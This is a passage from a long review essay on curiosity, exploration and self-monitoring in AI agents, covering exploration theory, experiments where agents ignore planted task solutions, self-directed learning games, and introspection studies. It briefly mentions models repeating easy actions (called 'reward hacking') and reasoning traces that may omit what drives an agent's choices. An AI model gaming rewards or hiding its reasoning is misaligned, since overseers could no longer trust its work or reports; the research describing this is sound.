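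A television showing static defeats this scheme of rewarding prediction error. The agent can't predict the next frame however long it watches, so it keeps earning reward and never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Schmidhuber's other proposal that year was to reward learning progress, so that the agent earns reward for reducing its error rather than for the error itself.

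Suppose the agent looks four times each at a new toy and at the static. Its error is 10, 6, 3 and 1 for the toy, and 10 every time for the static. A reward for surprise gives the agent 20 points for the toy and 40 for the static. A reward for progress gives it 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points for the toy and nothing for the static. The agent gets nothing for a blank wall under either rule, because it can predict the wall perfectly from the start.

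*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a simple version of the problem to compare exploration methods. The agent starts on the border between two halves of a 900-square grid. It can learn to predict what each square shows in one half, but the squares in the other half show something random every time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the problem unsolved and proposes another reward for progress, drawing on evidence that people also track their progress when they explore.

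Progress is harder to measure than surprise because it is the difference between two estimates, both of which may be noisy. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *WorldLLM*, which used a text game where water makes seeds grow and animals grow by eating the plants. One language model predicted the result of each action using written hypotheses, and another revised the hypotheses. A small separate network chose the actions and earned reward for either surprise or progress.

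Levy and colleagues scored how well the system learned to predict the growing of a plant, with 0 meaning that the hypotheses were no help and 1 meaning perfect prediction. The reward for surprise led to a score of 0.62. The plain reward for progress led to −0.07, because the network spent most of its time moving around. When progress was measured over hand-defined groups of similar actions, the score rose to 0.42. The game favoured the reward for surprise because its most complex events also had the longest descriptions, which are harder to predict. The ranking might well be different in a world full of random noise.

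Both rewards are given for learning whether or not it helps with anything else, so they are closer to a desire to know for its own sake than a value-of-information calculation is. Engineers also use "curiosity" more loosely. *CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for a mug by asking where it could be. The robot ranks possible investigations by how much uncertainty they would remove about the task and how useful any skill it would have to learn would be, minus the effort required. It may learn to open a drawer because the mug could be inside. Once it has the information it needs, it returns to the task.

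In simulated scenes where the robot knew neither where the object was nor how to do something the task required, it succeeded in 50% to 80% of trials, depending on the scene. Wang and colleagues call the robot's behavior "task-directed curiosity", and the uncurious system would look for a mug in the same way.

### The risk of stopping too soon and the risk of never stopping

AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest score on the Legg-Hutter measure, is theorists' usual example of an agent that explores only for reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts it with agents that earn a bonus for novelty. AIXI explores only where it expects the results to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) calls AIXI's tendency to reduce uncertainty "curiosity", but the tendency comes from planning for reward.

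*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an ideal agent that stops exploring. At each step, the agent can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives nothing until some unknown moment, and 1 from then on. The agent starts by assigning a probability of 1/2 to this moment never coming and 1/4 to it having already come. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

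On a scale where a reward of 0.5 at every step is worth 0.5 in total, pressing the right button once at the start and returning to the left button if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, where 0.45 is the value of getting nothing now and 0.5 at every later step. The agent should therefore try the right button. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should press the left button from then on. If the right button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out, even though its decision to stop was correct on the evidence it had.

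A bad set of starting beliefs can stop an agent from exploring at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a version of AIXI that starts with a high probability that any departure from a particular routine will lead to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. If that probability is 10/11, a departure is worth at most 1/11 (about 0.09), so the agent will keep to the routine as long as it expects the routine to yield more than 0.1. The agent never corrects this belief because it never sees what happens when it does something else.

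This is the best theoretical argument for giving a machine curiosity, since a reward for learning could lead the agent to depart from its routine. Leike and Hutter mention an extra exploration component as a remedy. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with such a component, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

Cohen and colleagues' agent usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. Occasionally it takes a step on an "expedition", a sequence of actions that it expects to change its beliefs as much as possible. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to take such a step. They compare this to a person who gets distracted by a chance to learn something without seeing how it would help. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the expeditions become rarer. They proved that in any environment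 a computer program could describe, the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position, provided it doesn't look further and further ahead over time. AIXI has no such guarantee.

The three worked out a drawback of this guarantee the following year. An agent that has the guarantee must keep trying everything, unless the world offers a way to get almost the maximum reward forever. If it gave up on some action after 1,000 failures, it would be ignoring the possibility that the next attempt would bring the maximum reward from then on. A world like that would have looked exactly the same until that attempt.

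Some of the actions the agent has to keep trying could destroy it. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Eventually it either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. This doesn't break the guarantee, because a ruined agent is doing as well as any agent could from its position. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

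Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor act for it whenever it would otherwise explore. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But it may never discover something better if the mentor wouldn't have tried it.

These results show that a rule for exploring can't make up for ignorance of the world. An agent that stops exploring may miss something good, but one that never completely stops will eventually do something disastrous if it can. To complete its tasks reliably, a system would therefore have to start with reasonable beliefs about what is worth trying, whether or not it is curious. The results concern agents that run forever and rule out no possible world, so they don't imply that a curious robot will soon wreck itself.

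### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors, and their standard comes from the research on rewards for surprise and progress. They would call an agent curious only if it meets these conditions:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
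2. Its predictions improve during the work because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject that somebody has given it. Open-ended curiosity requires the fifth as well.

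They illustrate the difference with two agents investigating a new material. One generates various hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts each experiment's result under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative experiment. For instance, if one hypothesis is that impurities cause cracks and another is that rapid cooling does, it skips any experiment for which both predict the same result. It then updates its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

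Language models could be said to learn as they go, because their predictions improve as relevant text builds up in the context, even though the network itself stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning can meet the conditions about predicting and updating. But they say it doesn't make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

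According to the paper, an agent can be curious only if it interacts with its environment and gets measurably better at predicting what will happen. Agents with tools seem to investigate too, since they run commands, read the results and change course, but by this standard that isn't enough to make them curious. The paper cites a study in which agents came across useful information and failed to act on it.

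These replies don't fully support the claim that current agents explore only by chance. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. By that standard, we don't know whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, is curious.

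They suggest a behavioural test for the condition about choosing actions. The experimenter offers the agent actions that are about equally useful for its task and sees whether it prefers the more informative one. This preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the agent's internal reward for learning. The uncurious system would have no such preference. But if its owner ordered it to learn everything it could about a material, better predictions would become its task, and it would work like the second agent in the example. So the first four conditions describe what a good investigator does, whether or not it cares about the answer.

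Being curious doesn't seem to require remembering what one learns, though benefiting from curiosity does seem to. A person who can't form new long-term memories can still be desperate to know what is in a box. Gwern's account fits this case better, because it treats memory as one of the things that make curiosity useful.

According to the paper, the system that Levy and colleagues built meets the first four conditions, but people defined the world it learned about and the kinds of hypotheses it could form. The AutoDiscovery system comes closest to choosing its own questions. It has no set research goal and earns reward when an experiment changes a language model's belief in a hypothesis, although people still supply the data. Even a system that met all five conditions might be following a reward that its designers chose. Its curiosity could still be real, just as ours is real even though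 evolution gave us the drive. Unlike the uncurious system, it would keep asking questions when no task needed the answers.

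## Experiments on curiosity in language models

An agent's behavior will rarely reveal whether it is curious, but experiments can at least show whether existing language models explore when exploring would help. A model that doesn't explore in those cases falls short even of the hypothetical system that completes any task without curiosity.

### Solutions left where agents would find them

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents for "environmental curiosity", the capability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. They put the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it.

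The researchers tested agents on three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, an agent does jobs such as processing data by typing commands. In SWE-Bench Verified, it fixes real bugs in software projects, and in AppWorld, it does everyday errands in simulated email, calendar and payment apps. For the first two, the researchers saved the solution as a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command to the agent's list of available commands, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They recorded separately whether the solution appeared in anything the agent read and whether the agent then opened it, ran it or asked for it.

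| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The ranges cover three models. On AppWorld, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b encountered the note in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53%. In one run, it listed the available apps, including "solution", then immediately read the help page for the phone.

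When the folder contained a file with the solution, gpt-oss-120b completed 55.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 44.5% without one. It would have completed many more if it had always opened the file. Opening it takes one command and might finish the task, so an agent doesn't need curiosity to do it, and a system that completes any task without curiosity would have opened it.

The agents' tools and reasoning effort affected how often they used the planted solution. When gpt-oss-120b had a file editor as well as the command line, it solved more SWE-Bench tasks but used the planted solution in only 11.3% of runs, compared with 17.4% without the editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Finding the solution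 more often explains some of the increase, but use also rose from 18% to 46% among runs that found it. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

A prompt to investigate every file also raised use of the planted answers on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. On the ordinary version of the benchmark, which has no planted answers, the same prompt raised success from 40% to 44.5%, so investigating is useful even without an answer to find.

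Narrow training had the opposite effect. The researchers trained one copy of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the narrowly trained copy succeeded on 44% of single attempts, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy. However, it used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more tasks. The researchers also tried three ways of training models to use what they found, but none worked.

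### Suspicion, cheating or inattention

Engländer and colleagues tested whether the agents had noticed the solutions but left them alone because they suspected a trap or thought that using them would be cheating. They had a language model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it came across the solution. No agent expressed suspicion. In at most 4.9% of cases, the agent said that it preferred to solve the task itself, the closest category to a worry about cheating. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 50% and 99.6% of these agents never mentioned the solution.

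This is good evidence that the agents stated no objection, but weaker evidence that they had none. A model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect its choices, and training against cheating could lead a model to pass over an answer key without comment. Unstated objections could be most common in gpt-oss-120b's runs on Terminal-Bench, where 45% of the agents that ignored the solution had mentioned it first.

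Two further results point to inattention. When the researchers named the file "README.md", which doesn't sound like an answer key, agents used it about as often as before. Use rose from 37% to 53% when a message, sent just after the agent first saw the file, asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The message gave no permission to use the solution, so it should have had little effect on agents that were holding back on principle. When the task told agents to find the file and run it, use reached 95%, which shows that they were able to use it.

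All the models in the study date from 2025 and none was a leading closed model, so the AppWorld percentages may not describe the best current systems. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, but those games require exploration, so the result doesn't show whether it would open a useful file that it wasn't looking for.

### Training agents to explore

Models also differ greatly in how well they explore when told to. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in simulated households, science laboratories and a crafting game, and asked them to gather as much useful information as they could. The score was the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that an agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and three small open models between 22% and 31%.

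Rewarding a small model, Qwen3-4B, only for finishing tasks made it worse at exploring. Its success rate rose from 23% to 74%, but its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. This supports earlier evidence that a reward for success may not teach an agent to explore, even when exploring would help.

Ye and colleagues then made about one in six training runs exploration practice, in which the agent was rewarded only for coverage. Success on tasks rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore first and keep notes. In failed runs, 63% of the actions of a model trained only on tasks were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. With exploration practice, 25% of actions were repeats and the recovery rate was 20%.

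A reward for coverage works like a curiosity bonus, except that people chose what was worth finding. The modest gain of about three points is evidence that such a bonus can help a weak system. But bad exploration can lower performance. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by about one or two points when it attempted tasks with notes from the small untrained models, but rose by 8.6 points with notes from Claude Opus 4.5.

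Developers can also use something other than the language model to explore. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses a "scout", a network far smaller than a language model, to try things out much faster. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found that language models working in groups often fail to discover each other's strengths. A set procedure for choosing partners improved their exploration and their results. A group of uncurious systems could follow the same procedure.

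### Choosing what to learn

In the experiments above, someone else decided what the agent should do. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, instead let models choose their own goals in a game about an apprentice alchemist. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some recipes build on others. After 144 turns of free choice, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes can be worked out from the rest.

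Five models played a text version of the game 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. The researchers compared them with 175 people who had played the game in an earlier study. Nobody had told these people about the test or paid them extra for learning recipes.

People succeeded in making their chosen potion on 40% of turns and got 64% right on the test of the six potions. They spread their choices almost evenly over the potions, and many went back over the recipes in cycles, as if rehearsing them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during free play but did much worse on the test, because they tended to settle on an easy potion and keep making it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on the six potions, though its 50 runs varied much less than 50 people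 would.

GPT-5 played at minimum reasoning effort, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Asking it to reason step by step somewhat reduced its drop on the test but hardly changed which potions it chose. Telling it to answer like a student also had little effect. The researchers later had GPT-5.4 play on the same screen as the human participants, and their conclusions stayed the same.

The repetition that Molinaro and colleagues call "reward hacking" is sensible for a player who aims to succeed on each turn, because success or failure is the only feedback and trying an unknown recipe usually fails. A system without curiosity might play this way, then learn all six recipes if told about the test.

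### What models report about their motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models directly how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all now several generations old. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and counting to a billion got a low one. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings were usually close (average correlation 0.88).

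The ratings were also somewhat related to behaviour. When models chose between two tasks in a separate session, the one they consistently chose had a rating about 12 points higher on average. Ratings correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with the quality of the work, as judged by another model, though this may be partly because models give high ratings to the kinds of task they do well. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its ratings and the quality of its work. Promising it $1,000 raised its ratings but did not reliably improve the work.

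The models may simply have learned how people talk about tasks. For instance, they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. The 162 people in a survey expected a typical human to be keen on this and an AI system not to be. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave "as if" they have motivation, but make no claim about the models' internal states.

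The models also rated each task for interest, challenge and value, and these three ratings largely rose and fell together. So even if the models' reports of motivation were sincere, the study can't separate curiosity from thinking that the task is worth doing.

### Questions that sound curious

Chatbots ask questions without being told to, and some of these questions sound curious. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it looked for an explanation, examined an assumption or opened up an alternative, so "What assumptions are you making?" counted and "Would you like me to continue?" did not. Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curious, depending on the collection. People wrote the assistant's replies in one collection, so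 only the other three are evidence about models, and most of those models are old.

The researchers then asked 50 people to compare three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question. People usually preferred the direct answer, but they more often chose the curious question when asked which reply would make them want to keep thinking about the topic. They were more open to questions in response to requests for advice or creative help than in response to requests for an explanation.

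Borah and colleagues called a curious question useful if it made the reader curious, a follow-up was appropriate and it wasn't a burden. They pooled people's votes and classed 18 questions as useful, 39 as not useful and 36 as ambiguous, so asking more of these questions would often annoy people.

These questions are weak evidence of curiosity in the model because most of them are meant to make the user think. A good tutor asks her pupils questions whose answers she already knows. The uncurious system would ask such questions too if its task were to help someone think through a problem. Borah and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, not a psychological state.

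### Agents left without a task

Running a model with no request seems like a natural test of curiosity, since the uncurious system does nothing between requests. The results depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten mostly small or older models in simulated public-service offices, such as a city's budget team and a hospital's ward planners. The files contained unfinished business, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. The prompts were as loose as "Do what you want." Agents read the records in 96.9% of 1,800 such runs, but created a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote nothing and carried on, often rereading the same files, until they reached the limit on turns or time.

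When the prompt asked agents for a short summary of the files, 86% produced something, but only half read the records first. Agents without a task read the files more often, though rereading them without using them isn't much like curiosity.

A stronger model with a more encouraging prompt behaved very differently. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, laid out pictures on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the simulator's builders didn't know.

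The agents kept notes, and what they learned was useful later. When the researchers asked them to get objects onto the island's highest point, they averaged 10.3, against 3.5 for agents new to the island. Erasing one agent's notes on how to make extra blocks cut the number of towers it could build from six to two. Some notes were wrong and made the agents perform worse. One agent built taller towers after the researchers erased its mistaken belief that it had to throw blocks into place. On the whole, though, the agents gained the benefit that Chollet sees in children's play.

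A file in the agents' workspace told them "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and the software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, so they were not only following their own inclinations. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file and with a shorter prompt. This is a fairer test of whether an agent needs to be told to be curious, though a model can still have habits from its training.

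In Szeider's runs without a task, GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised about its own nature. He thinks these patterns probably come from training data. Instructions can also suppress activity. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents running for long periods in an open online world, found that at first they did little except react to others. Its developers then made changes that included removing instructions that had discouraged autonomy.

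Whether a model is idle or active is poor evidence of whether it is curious. In Kozachek and Srivastava's office experiments, agents wrote in 32.4% of the open-ended runs that they needed an instruction, but the software gave them no way to ask for one. A prompt, a loop or a habit from training could make a model active without curiosity.

A better test would be a stricter version of the one Amayuelas and colleagues suggest. Getting the information would make the agent do worse on its task, and the information couldn't help with that task or any later one. Of these experiments, the alchemy game comes closest. Trying a new recipe there usually meant giving up a success and earning nothing, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro learned all six. But it may have treated learning as part of an apprentice's role, which would make learning the recipes its task. These studies measure behaviour that curiosity would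 produce, not the motive itself.

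## Questioning one's own answers and one's own aims

A person who never questioned her answers would make avoidable mistakes, and if she never questioned her orders, she might do much worse. Both look like failures of intelligence. The uncurious system doesn't question its answers or orders unprompted, although it corrects its work whenever a task requires it. If every intelligent act had to begin with reflection, the system would lack something essential to intelligence.

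### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called this view of intelligent action the "intellectualist legend". According to the legend, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook, and a hero must hear a moral rule in his head before he swims out to save a drowning man.

Ryle objected to the view that an act is intelligent only because intelligent reflection came before it. People can consider rules well or badly, and someone who called to mind a cooking recipe instead of a relevant rule would be reflecting foolishly. So the reflection would itself need earlier reflection about which rules to consider, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. In an earlier address, Ryle compared this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody had any money. He saw the same problem in applying a rule, since a soldier who accepts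 all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to see what they require on a particular battlefield.

Reviewing an action beforehand is not enough to make it intelligent, because the review itself can be done unintelligently. If the office assistant reviewed every booking before making it, it might check the spelling of the hotel's name three times and never look at the date. A second review, of the first, could go wrong in the same way. At some point the assistant has to do something intelligently without having reflected on it first.

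The best-known reply comes from the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, one of the two premises the regress needs is that people use their knowledge of how to do a thing whenever they do it. Stanley and Williamson accept this only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. Bringing a fact to mind can also be unintentional, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes. When it is unintentional, it doesn't draw on further knowledge, so the regress stops.

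The other premise is that people have to contemplate a fact before they can use it. Carl Ginet had already given a counterexample. Every time he leaves a room, he automatically uses his knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without putting the fact into words.

In *Against Intellectualism*, Alva Noë thinks that some regress argument succeeds. He suggests that the driver may contemplate the red light intentionally but unconsciously. According to the encyclopedia, there is no clear reason to think that this happens every time. Weatherson's later version of the argument avoids the word "intentional". Remembering to check the blind spot while reversing can be intelligent even if the driver never decided to remember, so picking out the right fact at the right moment may itself require know-how.

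The dispute is still open, but much of it concerns what kind of knowledge a skill is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that by "knowing that" Ryle meant considering recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions. Stanley and Williamson avoid the regress by allowing people to act on what they know without stopping to consider it. So neither side gives a reason to require self-questioning before each intelligent act.

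### Habit and intelligent practice

But Ryle didn't think good performance was enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," he wrote. An intelligent performer is ready to notice and correct lapses, and to build on what worked.

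Gilbert Ryle said that each performance of a habit is a replica of the ones before, whereas in intelligent practice earlier performances modify later ones. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, repeating the motions until he could do them in his sleep. Map-reading takes judgment, which a soldier acquires by training. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark is teaching himself how to walk there as he goes.

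The uncurious system is much more like Ryle's mountaineer than his seal. Ryle judges whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill by looking at how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and at whether he can advise his neighbour. The system would do well on these tests. Being ready to correct a lapse also doesn't require actual doubt. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey, but he is prepared for it, and this shows in how he handles the car on an empty road.

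Ryle says that in intelligent practice "the agent is still learning", which seems to exclude a version of the system that already does everything perfectly. But he was describing people, who can always improve. A system that performs perfectly might have nothing left to learn and still be ready for the unexpected.

### The value of knowing which answers are doubtful

Self-monitoring means tracking how likely one's own answers or actions are to be wrong. Its value is easiest to see in systems that make mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One flags 25 answers as doubtful, including 16 of its 20 errors. The other flags none. The owner has time to check 25 answers and can correct any error she finds.

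| | Flags doubtful answers | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 4 of 75 (5.3%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Errors she finds in 25 checks | 16 | about 5 |
| Right answers after checking | 96 | about 85 |

With the second system she has to pick answers at random, and she would need about 80 checks to find 16 errors.

Useful flags depend on what *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones by how confident one is. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it reports 80% confidence in every answer, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but the owner can't tell which answers to check. If it reports 60% for every right answer and 50%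 for every wrong one, it is poorly calibrated, but she can find all 20 errors by checking the answers marked 50%.

A system that never errs gains nothing from flagging doubtful answers or checking its work, because every flag would be a false alarm and every check would confirm the original answer. The absence of this kind of self-questioning therefore can't count against such a system's intelligence.

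The uncurious system would still need to express uncertainty about the world. If its owner asks whether tomorrow's train will be late, the best possible answer may be "probably not". The system can be unsure about the train without suspecting that it has made a mistake. Real systems face both kinds of uncertainty and often can't tell which one they have.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

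*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026) reviews research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. It reports that models' confidence is generally a weak to moderate guide to which of their answers are right. Small models are commonly overconfident on many kinds of tasks, and large ones mainly on hard tasks. Models have outperformed people on some tasks, such as judging their own predictions of American football games, but those experiments tended to be small, some with fewer than 50 examples.

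Better performance doesn't always bring better self-assessment. Long written reasoning can raise a model's score while making it worse at judging its own answers. Models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as the task becomes familiar. But GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could describe how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision about as well as people can.

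*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compares models with people directly. In one of its studies, which used questions whose answers nobody could look up, the people and nearly all the models were overconfident. All the models except ChatGPT were better calibrated than the people. Individual people were better than every model except Gemini at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones, but both people and models were close to chance at this.

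The study also recorded confidence estimates before and after the questions. People and Claude Haiku gave better estimates afterwards, while the other models gave worse ones. In Ryle's terms, most of the models did not use one performance to correct the next. Newer models have since been released, though, and in other experiments further training has made confidence match accuracy much more closely.

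Language models can match experts on medical exams, but their scores can be misleading. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence, and noticing when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, includes malformed questions, altered answers and questions about things that don't exist. If a question asked how to treat an invented disease, for instance, a model that picked the most plausible treatment would fail.

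*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues against treating metacognition as a single ability. A model might be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but bad at noticing that none of the options is correct, or it might recognise a question as unanswerable and answer it anyway. This seems right, so "lacks metacognition" is too broad a verdict. The practical point still holds, because a doctor needs all of these abilities. An uncurious system that completes any task would need them too, since it can't properly answer a question about an invented disease without noticing that the disease is invented.

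Models sometimes fail because they don't use information they have. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a model's internal states carried information about how likely it was to succeed, yet the model didn't adapt its behaviour. Researchers used such information by training a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal numbers, which improved decisions about when the model should use a tool. The models that could correct a false claim presented alone but let it pass inside a writing task had a similar gap between what they could do and what they did unasked.

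### Looking inward

A system could flag a doubtful answer because it has some access to its own workings, or because it knows that answers to that sort of question are often wrong. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain the difference. Other people have to judge whether you are hungry from what you do and say, but you know without observing your own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access.

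Models sometimes appear to introspect when they don't. In one experiment, a model reported its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But a different model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and text, so the report didn't require any special access to the model's own workings.

Other experiments gave mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, so it seems to have used information that wasn't in those records. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models' answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

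In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tried planting an internal state in Claude and asking the model to report it. He recorded Claude's activations, the numbers that pass through the network, while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control text. The difference represented "all caps". He then told Claude that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added this difference to its activations, and asked what it noticed.

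Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, apparently about loudness or shouting. It reported this at once, before the injection had affected its text, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own words. With the best settings, it detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey stresses that detection usually failed.

Another of his experiments comes closer to questioning one's own answers. He put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, Claude called it an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the activations from just before the reply, Claude said the word was intentional. It seems to have consulted some record of what it had been about to say.

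Later work found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma3-27B detected some injections and never reported one that hadn't happened. Before the later stages of its training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. When the researchers suppressed the trained model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, mainly by having it read a document arguing that AI can introspect. So a model's denial that it notices anything is poor evidence that it can't.

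A system's claim to have noticed something may also be poor evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could often tell that something was odd without being able to say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had appeared to detect real injections, often reported one in this condition too. They still couldn't separate the two cases when the researchers offered "manipulated by the text" as an answer. Their success may therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some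 number got too large would also be right quite often, without monitoring anything as its own thought.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the network to see whether a decision and the model's report of it share the same computational structure, which would be better evidence than any report.

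Whether the warning is reliable matters more to the owner than where it comes from. An assistant whose records showed that one in ten of its bookings in Portugal had gone wrong could flag the next one without any introspection. Ryle thought that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. Whether or not he was right, if a system could judge its own work as well as an expert observer could, it would have all the self-monitoring its tasks require.

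### A definition that requires self-monitoring

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, the February 2026 theory that requires self-monitoring for intelligence, measures how closely a system's actions connect with their results by a fraction called P:

P = MI(S, A; S′) ÷ (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

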